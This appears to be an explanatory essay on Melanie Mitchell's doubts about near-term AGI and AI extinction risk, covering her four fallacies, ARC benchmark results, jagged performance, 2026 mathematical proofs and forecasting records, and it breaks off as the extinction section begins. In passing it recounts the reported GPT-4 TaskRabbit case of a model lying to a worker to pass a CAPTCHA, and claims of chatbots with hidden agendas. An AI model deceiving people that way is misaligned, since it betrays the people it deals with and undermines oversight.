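# Melanie Mitchell's skepticism about AGI claims and AI extinction warnings

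## What is Mitchell's newsletter, and why does it hold that AI is harder than it looks?

Melanie Mitchell is an American computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research center in New Mexico. She has worked on artificial intelligence since the 1980s and writes "AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans", a Substack newsletter for general readers. Many of her posts dispute either the claim that AI with human-level intelligence is near or already here, or the claim that AI could wipe out humanity. Eminent researchers defend both claims, and Mitchell is among the better-known scientists who doubt them.

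Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, though researchers have never agreed on a definition. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly every cognitive task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Most of the current argument is about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Mitchell explains them in *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay The Yale Review published on June 8, 2026. An LLM is a neural network, a program built from layers of simple simulated neurons. During training, it receives a passage of text and assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate program then adjusts the connections between the neurons to raise the probability of the correct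 word. Repeating this over vast amounts of text enables the network to produce fluent language, and further training enables it to converse, write code and solve problems. Developers compare LLMs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items. One popular benchmark, GSM-8K, consists of more than eight thousand elementary-school math word problems.

### Mitchell's research and the newsletter

Mitchell came to the field through Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and kept phoning him until he took her on. For her doctorate at the University of Michigan, finished in 1990, she wrote Copycat, a program that solved analogies between strings of letters. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to? Most people answer *ijl*, because they take the rule to be "replace the last letter with the one after it". The rule "replace the last letter with *d*" fits the example equally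 well, but it gives *ijd*, which strikes people as silly. Mitchell uses "abstraction" to mean choosing the description that carries over to a new case, and she and Hofstadter regard this kind of analogy-making as the core of high-level thought.

Mitchell still works on this question, and her 2026 publications include a paper with Beger and others on how to tell performance from competence in tests of humanlike abstract reasoning. A system can score well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure, and much of her skepticism starts from that possibility.

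The newsletter is named after Mitchell's October 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. The Santa Fe Institute's *New book* (2019) presented the book as an account of how AI tools work and of their "realistic limits". Mitchell was posting on Substack by 2023, and the directory Sidestack lists more than 61,000 free subscribers. The latest known post, *On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"* (June 2026), briefly announces the Yale Review essay and promises more pieces.

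Mitchell often turns a public claim into a question and uses it as her title, such as "Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?" (December 2024) or "AI learns to reason (or does it?)" (March 2025). She then traces the claim to its source and checks whether the evidence supports it. An early example was the story that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had hired a worker through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and had lied to the worker about it. Mitchell went back to the report by the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test. In *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, a blogger describes reading the same story in print, wondering how a program that could not handle a CAPTCHA had managed an online payment system, and finding Mitchell's analysis through a search. Mitchell similarly examined the widespread claim that half of AI researchers see a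 10% chance of AI killing everyone. Sundin pointed readers to that post in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*.

In September 2025 Mitchell criticized Thomas Friedman, a *New York Times* columnist who had warned of approaching superintelligence. According to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, Friedman relied heavily on comments from a friend, the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie. Friedman's examples included an AI that "taught itself" new languages and chatbots with hidden agendas. Mitchell replied that training data could explain such cases and that others had already debunked them.

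Work of this kind can show that an argument for a conclusion is bad, but the conclusion may still be true for other reasons. Mitchell gave a more general reason to expect AI to disappoint in a paper she wrote in April 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared.

### Springs, winters and four fallacies

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell starts with the field's past predictions. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, declared that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A few years later Marvin Minsky expected the main problems to be solved "within a generation". Funding collapsed in the 1970s, recovered in the early 1980s with "expert systems" (programs that apply rules written down by human specialists), and collapsed again at the end of that decade when those programs failed in situations their authors had not foreseen. Researchers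 call the booms AI springs and the busts AI winters. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, advisers told her to keep the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

She traces the repeated overconfidence to four mistaken assumptions about intelligence. (A talk she gave under the same title listed five, according to the workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021).) A mistake in the reasoning behind a forecast makes it unreliable, but doesn't make the opposite forecast reliable. Mitchell had earlier said she was certain of the opposite forecast. A 2018 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog took its headline, "I'm certain these latest forecasts will fall short as well," from her *New York Times* article on the latest predictions of human-level AI. Each of the four therefore needs a separate check of whether it shows that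 AGI is far off, or only that people who expect it soon are too sure of themselves.

### Is narrow intelligence on a continuum with general intelligence?

People tend to treat success at one task as a step toward general intelligence. Mitchell's examples range from IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, both of which admirers described as such steps. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Hubert Dreyfus and Mitchell argue that general intelligence also requires common sense, which is a grasp of how objects, people and causes behave and the ability to use it in unfamiliar situations.

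A reviewer on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI risk, answered the paper point by point in *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*. The reviewer accepts that researchers often take an advance to be more general than it is, but gives two reasons to think that progress on narrow tasks carries over to general intelligence. First, techniques from one game have spread to others, which is how DeepMind moved so quickly from AlphaGo, its Go program, to MuZero, which learned several games. Second, GPT-3 was already somewhat general. If chess covers 0.001% of what a general intelligence can do and GPT-3 covers 1%, then GPT-3 covers 1,000 times as much as chess and is only a factor of 100 below the goal. The reviewer admits that these percentages are guesses, so the calculation only illustrates the view. Other readers of the paper pointed out that GPT-3 could pick up a new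 task from a handful of examples in its prompt, which no chess program could do.

Later events favor the critics here. A single chatbot can now converse on almost any subject, write complicated code and work through advanced mathematics, so "narrow" describes it poorly. Mitchell's more recent objection, that such systems have uneven abilities, is a different one. The monkey comparison also assumes what is in dispute. We know that climbing trees won't get anyone near the moon because we know roughly what a rocket is, but nobody has comparable knowledge of AGI, as Mitchell herself insists. The first-step fallacy is a good reason to doubt that an impressive result means AGI will arrive soon, but it doesn't show how far away AGI is.

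### Are easy things easy and hard things hard?

The next assumption is that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for machines. Experience suggests the opposite. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers readily handled checkers and intelligence tests but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He attributed this paradox to evolution. Perception and movement rest on roughly a billion years of development and run without our noticing, while deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent layer on top.

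Mitchell finds the mistake in a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said in 2016 that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a person less than a second. But looking at a street for even a second takes a great deal of unconscious work. She also finds the mistake in DeepMind's description of Go as "one of the most challenging of domains". Go is challenging for people, but in 2021 charades, which requires acting and guessing what others are thinking, was much harder for a machine.

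The LessWrong reviewer agrees with this history but thinks machine-learning researchers absorbed the lesson long ago. A stronger reply is that if chess and Go turned out to be easy for machines, mathematics and physics might too, and Moravec's paradox would then be a reason to expect some startling successes early. A defender of Mitchell could answer, as one reader did, that board games are finite, with few pieces and few legal moves, while mathematics is open-ended. But machines have made progress in mathematics despite that difference. By June 2026 Mitchell herself, writing in The Yale Review, was listing gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and help with long-standing mathematical problems among AI's achievements.

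Her list of things that are easy for people and very hard for machines has also held up only in part. It included walking down a crowded sidewalk and carrying on a conversation. The abstract of the 2021 paper listed conversational companions, along with self-driving cars and housekeeping robots, as technologies that had proved much harder than expected. Within two years, chatbots could hold a conversation. Moravec's paradox is a good reason not to judge how hard a task is for machines by how hard it is for people. But it can't be used to predict which easy task machines will master next, or when, so it doesn't support a long timeline over a short one.

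### Wishful mnemonics

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers were fooling themselves with labels he called "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what they needed to prove. McDermott advised naming the loop "G0034" and then seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood something.

Mitchell thinks that the habit has spread through the whole field, beginning with the words "neural" and "learning". An IBM executive said that Watson, the company's question-answering system, could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. AlphaGo's lead researcher said that the program had not "thought" it would win until near the end of a match. The names of benchmarks can mislead in the same way. When programs outscored people on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset and similar tests,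 headlines said that computers were becoming better readers than humans. But the tests were limited, and a program can pass many tests of this kind by a shortcut, using a statistical pattern that happens to go with the right answers. In The Yale Review, Mitchell describes a network from 2018 that sorted photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. It was highly accurate, but it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because doctors had often photographed the dangerous ones next to a ruler.

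Mitchell, whose background is in analogy, holds that thinking by analogy is natural and central to intelligence. According to the workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, she thinks it can also go wrong by leading people to credit machines with abilities they lack. For example, we say that a program "reads" and then unthinkingly assume that it does everything else a person does when reading.

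Even hostile readers concede most of this. The LessWrong reviewer mainly wants to distinguish between audiences. In the reviewer's view, the shorthand does researchers little harm because they can translate "AlphaGo's goal" into a statement about the quantity that training minimizes. The public can't do this, but the reviewer would rather have better science reporters than a new technical vocabulary. Mitchell had anticipated this defense, and she thinks the shorthand also influences experts without their noticing. Another reader of the paper gives an example that supports her. Programs that "plan" often search through enormous numbers of possible moves, which is nothing like how a person plans a trip, and the shared word hides the difference.

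This is probably the most durable of the four points, and the one with the least bearing on timing. Renaming a loop G0034 removes a bad reason to believe that it understands, without giving any reason to believe that it doesn't. The program can still do everything it could do before. In an interview with Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, Mitchell was still worried about anthropomorphism, which means describing machines in terms of human thoughts, wishes or motives. By then her concern was political, because people were calling AI systems devious and scheming, and politicians were making policy on that basis.

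### Is intelligence all in the brain?

The last assumption is that intelligence is information processing, which could in principle run on any suitable hardware without a body. Most AI research has relied on this assumption since the field was founded. Mitchell responds "No body needed!" to a 2020 estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain, given the right software.

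She counters this with embodied cognition, a research program in psychology and neuroscience which holds that thought depends on perception, action and emotion. The brain's systems for thinking are richly connected to its systems for sensing and moving. Abstract ideas seem to depend on bodily ones, and linguists find signs of this in the physical metaphors of everyday speech. Mitchell concludes that human intelligence is tightly integrated, and that feelings, desires, a sense of self and common sense may be inseparable from reasoning. She also uses this conclusion to argue against scenarios of a superintelligence with a single inhuman goal, which is a separate argument with its own replies.

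The LessWrong reviewer thinks the paper is weakest here. If the body does some of our thinking, the reviewer argues, matching a human might take 2, 10 or even 100 times the computing power of the brain alone. On Carlsmith's estimate, that would mean at most 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, which would delay human-level AI by some years but not prevent it. The reviewer also cites the "bitter lesson", the observation that more computing power has tended in the long run to beat methods built on insight into human thought.

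That reply treats the body as extra computing power, which is not quite what the psychologists mean. A commenter on the review made a better case for bodies, arguing that a child who pushes a block one way and then another is running a controlled experiment, and that a thousand such trials teach more about cause and effect than hours of video. On this account, a body matters because it produces good data, but the commenter acknowledged that a robot arm or an accurate simulation could do the same. Others objected that the thesis is hard to define. If embodiment means that concepts draw on several senses, some models were already learning from pictures and captions together in 2021. If it means perceiving and acting, any program that learns by playing a game is embodied.

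The broadest objection is that facts about human minds don't settle what other minds must be like. The workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* counters that it would be hasty to dismiss these features as quirks of human design, since any general intelligence might need them to some degree. That is possible, but it would have to be shown, and evidence from one species cannot show it.

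This is the only one of Mitchell's four points that could, if true in its strong form, put AGI a long way off for systems trained mostly on text. She does not now hold the strong form. Asked about the view that intelligence requires a body, she told Riley, "I'm agnostic on that", and added that a body certainly makes learning more efficient. So far, companies have made up for inefficient learning with more data and more computers.

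### Self-driving cars in 2020 and in 2026

Mitchell opens the 2021 paper with forecasts about self-driving cars that had not come true by 2020. In 2015 *The Guardian* predicted that from 2020 its readers would be permanent backseat drivers. *Business Insider* predicted 10 million self-driving cars on the road by then. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million fully self-driving cars within a year.

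By late 2026 driverless cars were an ordinary sight in several American cities. Fortune reported in "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (November 2026) that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's own analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. In the same month as the Fortune report, California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, while continuing service in cities.

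The school-bus incidents are the kind of failure that Mitchell's paper would lead one to expect. Every learner driver is taught what a stopped school bus with flashing lights means, yet a program that has driven millions of miles can still get it wrong. But such failures settle little, because cars that make mistakes a person wouldn't make can still be much safer than people overall. By 2020 it was clear that forecasters had the date wrong, but within a few years driverless taxis were carrying millions of passengers, so anyone who had taken the missed forecasts as proof that such taxis were a distant prospect was also wrong.

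McDermott warned in 1984 that a failure of autonomous vehicles might help to bring on an AI winter, and one arrived about five years later. Mitchell quoted the warning in 2021 and judged that the cycle of springs and winters was "likely to continue". The missed deadlines of 2020 have not led to a winter, though one may still come, and Mitchell told Riley in March 2026 that the speed of AI's rise had surprised her in many ways.

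### What Mitchell does not claim

Mitchell was not arguing that AGI is impossible. She wrote in 2021 that researchers were still debating whether bigger networks and more data would bring real understanding, or whether something more fundamental was missing. To make progress, she recommended giving machines the basic knowledge of space, time, cause and other agents that infants have, and studying how children build on it. She gave no date for AGI, which frustrated some readers, who wanted skeptics to make numerical forecasts that could later be scored against the optimists' forecasts.

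In The Yale Review, Mitchell credits AI with major improvements in weather prediction and drug design, and accepts that it can assist or even replace human intelligence in some domains. "There are die-hard AI haters, but I'm not one of them," she told Riley. Her fears are close to those of the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum in the 1960s and 1970s. She worries that people will see these systems as something like persons, trust them too much, hand over control to them, and lose the habit of thinking for themselves.

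## Why does Mitchell doubt that AGI is near or already here?

Mitchell gives no date for AGI partly because she doubts the term has a clear meaning. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, an essay for *Science*, Mitchell (2024) observed that governments and the largest technology companies were making important decisions based on what they expected AGI to do, while AI researchers still disagreed about whether the idea was coherent.

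### What would count as AGI?

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Mitchell traces the popularity of the term AGI to computer scientists of the late 1990s and early 2000s who wanted to restore the field's original ambition after projects such as Deep Blue had narrowed it. In 1970 Minsky had described that ambition as a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and tell a joke. Greasing the car turned out to be harder than playing chess, and definitions of AGI became narrower as a result. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind now includes only "cognitive" tasks. OpenAI's definition requires systems to outperform people at "most economically valuable work", and Mitchell notes that "most" leaves out the physical jobs that robots can't yet do.

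She thinks these definitions reflect a disagreement about what intelligence is. Many AI researchers picture intelligence as a single agent maximizing a reward. DeepMind, for example, trained AlphaGo to win games, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict the next word. If intelligence is the ability to maximize a reward, a machine could use it to improve its own software, get better at improving itself, and soon be thousands of times more intelligent than people.

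Mitchell argues that most people who study minds see intelligence as a mix of general and specialized abilities that suits a creature's way of life, rather than a single quantity that can be turned up. It draws on bodily and emotional experience and depends heavily on other people. A person's success probably depends more on understanding others and learning from them than on "optimization power". She therefore doubts that a machine could simply rewrite itself into a genius. People can't re-engineer their own brains, and they have become more capable mainly by building computers, schools and libraries.

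The comparison with brains is weak at that point because an AI system's code and connection strengths are computer files that engineers edit every day, and nobody can edit a brain that way. An AI system can also use computers and libraries. Mitchell could be entirely right about human intelligence without explaining how a machine would improve.

Bowen Xu, a doctoral student at Temple University who works on AGI, translated the essay into Chinese and published an answer two days after it appeared. In *Response to “Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence”* (2024), he credits Mitchell with setting out the mainstream views in AI and cognitive science, but thinks many of the essay's claims are open to question. He points out, for instance, that the speculation about AGI starts from a particular definition of intelligence, based on reward. Other definitions exist within AI. In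 *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, for example, ARC Prize, which runs a well-known series of puzzle tests, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. This definition doesn't involve reward, so criticism of reward maximization doesn't apply to it.

In early 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in a *Nature* commentary that AGI has already arrived. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent". They reach it by addressing what they see as confusions, comparing machines with people on fair terms, and not treating human intelligence as the only kind. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, connects their claim to Alan Turing's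 1950 proposal to ask whether a machine could pass for a person in a written conversation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, wrote a rejoinder with co-authors.

The two sides disagree partly about what "AGI" means. A chatbot that can discuss contract law, fix a program and do advanced mathematics is general in a way that Deep Blue was not, and if that is enough, Chen and his colleagues are right. OpenAI's standard is much higher, because it concerns most of the work people do for pay. But the two sides also have a factual disagreement about how reliable these abilities are outside the tests that seem to demonstrate them.

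### Why a high score can mislead

"Jagged intelligence" means strong performance on some tasks alongside surprising failures on similar ones. A person who is good at one kind of problem is usually good at related kinds, and Mitchell argues in The Yale Review that this doesn't hold for AI. If she is right, a benchmark score is weaker evidence of a machine's broader abilities than the same score would be of a person's.

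She gives several reasons to distrust the scores. The test questions, or close relatives of them, may have been in the training data. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Testers usually report only accuracy, without checking whether a reworded question gets the same answer. A program can also be right for the wrong reasons, like the skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photos. And bar exams and IQ tests are based on the assumption that the candidate hasn't memorized a large part of the internet.

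Psychologists faced similar problems long ago. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her 2025 keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Mitchell describes Clever Hans, a German horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. An official inquiry in 1904 found his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans stopped tapping when he saw tiny, involuntary changes in the questioner's expression.

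Mitchell wants AI researchers to run this kind of control experiment. She also wants them to vary the questions, study the errors, and try to replicate one another's results, though conference reviewers tend to dismiss replications as "incremental". She offers as a model a dispute among psychologists over whether babies prefer helpful puppets to unhelpful ones. One team reported in 2007 that they do. Another suggested in 2012 that the babies simply liked watching a puppet bounce, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no preference.

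### ARC, from o3 to GPT-6 Astra

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is the benchmark Mitchell has followed most closely. The computer scientist François Chollet published it in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Mitchell liked ARC because a solver was supposed to need almost no practice, only a handful of examples, and little computing power.

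In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 75.7% on a set of 100 ARC puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computing power. The model was one of the first "reasoning" models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering. Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough". In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Mitchell called it "quite amazing" and then described how o3 had achieved it. OpenAI had trained o3 on 300 of ARC's practice puzzles. For the higher score, the model made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and submitted the most frequent answer, at an estimated cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, paying a human costs about $5 per puzzle.

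Mitchell first described this on social media as "brute-force compute", but she withdrew the phrase in the post because o3 generates its attempts intelligently. Her larger doubt was whether o3 had grasped the ideas the puzzles were meant to test. She recalled a DeepMind program that had mastered Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. When researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the program's performance collapsed. It seemed to have learned which moves went with which pixel patterns, without any concept of a paddle.

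Mitchell returned to the question in October 2025 with a post titled "Do AI Reasoning Models Abstract and Reason Like Humans?", based on research by Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025). *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each model had to produce the answer grid and state the rule in words. The team then sorted the rules into those the puzzle's designer intended, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that were wrong.

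When the models received the grids as numbers, with each number standing for a color, o3 got up to 77% of the answers right, compared with 73% for people, who saw pictures. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by color number, and delete the first two. This rule fit every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

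Beger and colleagues don't count unintended rules as errors, but they argue that a rule about color codes is less likely to work in a new setting, as Gemini's failure on that test grid illustrates. Their argument responds to an obvious objection, in the spirit of the *Nature* commentary, that this marks a machine down for not thinking like a person. The human figure is less certain than it looks, though, because the team couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers, and nobody checked whether people would take similar shortcuts if they had to work from numbers.

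The study also found that accuracy can understate a model's ability. When the models had to work from pictures, o3's accuracy fell to 6%, or 29% if it could write and run computer code. Yet with code it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles, so it had often understood a puzzle but failed to produce the correct answer.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games without instructions. The player has to explore, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that the leading models all scored below 1% at launch. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its harness, the software around a model that controls what it can see and remember. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness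 also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the "AGI era" based on the higher score. The gap between the scores is a poor reason to dismiss the result, because the second harness supplies memory, which human players already have, and ARC Prize does not describe it as supplying knowledge of the games. The lower score does show that Astra was much worse at deciding what to write down than at solving the games.

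Astra's efficiency is harder for a skeptic to explain. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of moves among those who finished each level. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer moves than the median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. Astra's notes also look like the abstractions Mitchell had found missing in o3. They record objects, how the objects interact, and which actions to take in which order.

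ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but doesn't call Astra AGI, because the games are small and predictable, with fixed goals. OpenAI's announcement is also odd by the company's own definition of AGI, because no score on puzzle games is evidence that a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

### How jagged is AI at the end of 2026?

Many of the failures Mitchell cites come from models that companies have since replaced. In work that appeared in February 2025, she and Martha Lewis tested GPT-3 and GPT-4 on letter-string analogies with rearranged or invented alphabets. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Large language models still lack general reasoning skills*, people coped with the changes far better than the models did. In The Yale Review, Mitchell cites a study by Apple researchers, which she dates to 2025, that added irrelevant details to school math problems.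 One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver has after picking 44, then 58, then twice 44, and mentions that five of them were rather small. The answer is 190 whatever their size, but every model tested did substantially worse when such details were added.

Another Apple paper from 2025, "The Illusion of Thinking", reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on puzzles past a certain complexity. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI blames Apple's results on a quirk in the training of obsolete models and says models since GPT-5.5 don't have the problem. Bubeck has an interest in saying so, but newer tests suggest that failures of this general kind have become much rarer.

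The best evidence comes from "Humanity's First Exam" (November 2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google. They put together 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average for those five fell to 86%.

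Ordinary slips could produce this drop, so it doesn't prove brittleness. A solver that is right 97% of the time and makes mistakes at random will get five questions in a row right only about 86% of the time. The researchers also chose questions on which models were likely to fail. Still, a machine left unsupervised has to be right every time, and failing about one easy question in seven by that standard is a lot. The jaggedness Mitchell describes remains, though much reduced.

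The remaining weakness is mostly in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the Google test. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. The o3 results of 2025 also suggested a weakness in vision, but the evidence is mixed. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgment, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category on real images, while people did better than all the base models on simulated scenes. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

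Newer evidence also supports the doubts about abstraction. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) is by a team that includes two researchers from the 2025 study. The team generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, partly because the original puzzles had been public since 2023 and recent models might have trained on them. The best model got 63% of the grids right but solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

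That is weak consistency, but if its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have solved all ten on only about 1% of the puzzles. The model seems to have the whole rule for some puzzles but not for others. When Mondorf and colleagues looked inside the models, they found that puzzles clustered by operation, such as moving or recoloring an object, even when the detailed rules were very different. The models had formed stable abstractions, but mostly not the higher-level ones that the designers had built the test around, such as "inside and outside". The team used only models that anyone can download, so the scores don't show how Astra or its rivals would perform.

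A team led by the University of Cambridge has tried to fix benchmarks in a way that Mitchell might welcome. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), the researchers build a profile of a model's abilities and use it to predict how the model will do on unfamiliar tasks. They think studies of AI reasoning contradict one another largely because the tests demand very different levels of the same abilities. If such profiles work well, researchers can map a model's jaggedness in advance.

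### What do the mathematical proofs of 2026 show?

The strongest challenge to Mitchell's doubts in 2026 came from mathematics. In May an OpenAI model settled the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946 and which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July, mathematicians had used Anthropic's Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. In "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample", Terence Tao (July 2026) noted that the counterexample is very quick to check and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI followed in November. On December 4 OpenAI released its disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, GeekRadar (December 2026) reported in "OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere".

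Contamination can't explain these results, because no training data contained the answers. The worry about right answers for wrong reasons is also much weaker for proofs. A proof consists of its reasons, so a mathematician or a proof-checking program can find the gap if they are bad, whereas a label such as "malignant" doesn't show why a classifier chose it.

Mitchell's remaining argument is about how the models reach their answers. She told Quanta Magazine that AI "reasoning" works, but that the text a model writes along the way doesn't necessarily reflect what is going on inside it, and that much of it can often be deleted. Experiments, mostly from 2024 and 2025, support this. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps. A team from Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps in some openly available models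 had minimal effect on the answer.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, suspects that the models do something between matching patterns and reasoning. He also suspects that they improve fastest in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers during training. Bubeck thinks it is more productive to discuss what the models can do. Mitchell partly agrees. She points out that AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is useful even though nobody understands how it arrives at its predictions. But when an answer is hard to check, she wants it to come from the right reasons, so that people can trust it.

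Her position has therefore become narrower. Brilliance at problems with checkable answers is quite plausibly a poor guide to judgment elsewhere, but it is no longer plausible that these systems only repeat what they have read. In "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" (Tao and others, September 2026), twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, made a similar distinction within their own subject. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but called this only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

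### Jobs, tasks and the forecasting record

Mitchell's last argument is that a job requires more than the tasks on which companies test AI, such as classifying a medical image or writing code to a given specification. A job involves knowing how many such tasks fit together and adapting when something unexpected happens. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would obviously do better. Mitchell writes in The Yale Review that ten years later, AI has replaced no radiologists and there is a shortage of them. She is equally skeptical of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that models might be 6 to 12 months from doing everything software engineers do, and of Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expects AI to replace 40% of jobs by 2030.

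People who expect AGI soon take the gap between clean tasks and messy work seriously. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), the podcast's host ranks it among the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. The best attempts to measure it are still small, unusual experiments, including simulated vending machines and a real café whose AI manager has to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

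But if benchmarks predict the workplace badly, they can lead people to underestimate AI's effect on jobs as well as overestimate it. An employer may need fewer people once AI does most of the tasks in a job, even if it can't do the whole job. In radiology, one famous forecast failed, but a fair test also has to count the forecasts that were too cautious.

Some recent forecasts of AI progress were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at a survey of expected benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

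Over a longer period, the errors were mostly underestimates. In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. The public and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were also too cautious, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

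Mitchell could reply that FrontierMath is one more benchmark, but she can't say that about revenue. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies had passed $100 billion in July. Customers don't pay that much for test scores, though they may be paying for help with tasks rather than for replacements for workers. The figure is hard to reconcile with a claim by the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, which Mitchell quotes with approval, that the AI community "consistently overestimates the real-world impact of the technology".

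## Why does Mitchell reject warnings of human extinction?

If AI is improving faster than most forecasters expected, any danger from very capable machines is also closer. Some of the people building these machines think the danger includes human extinction. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the odds of extinction within the next decade at over 10% and says the company still has no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes extinction, and Elon Musk has put the chance as high as 20%.

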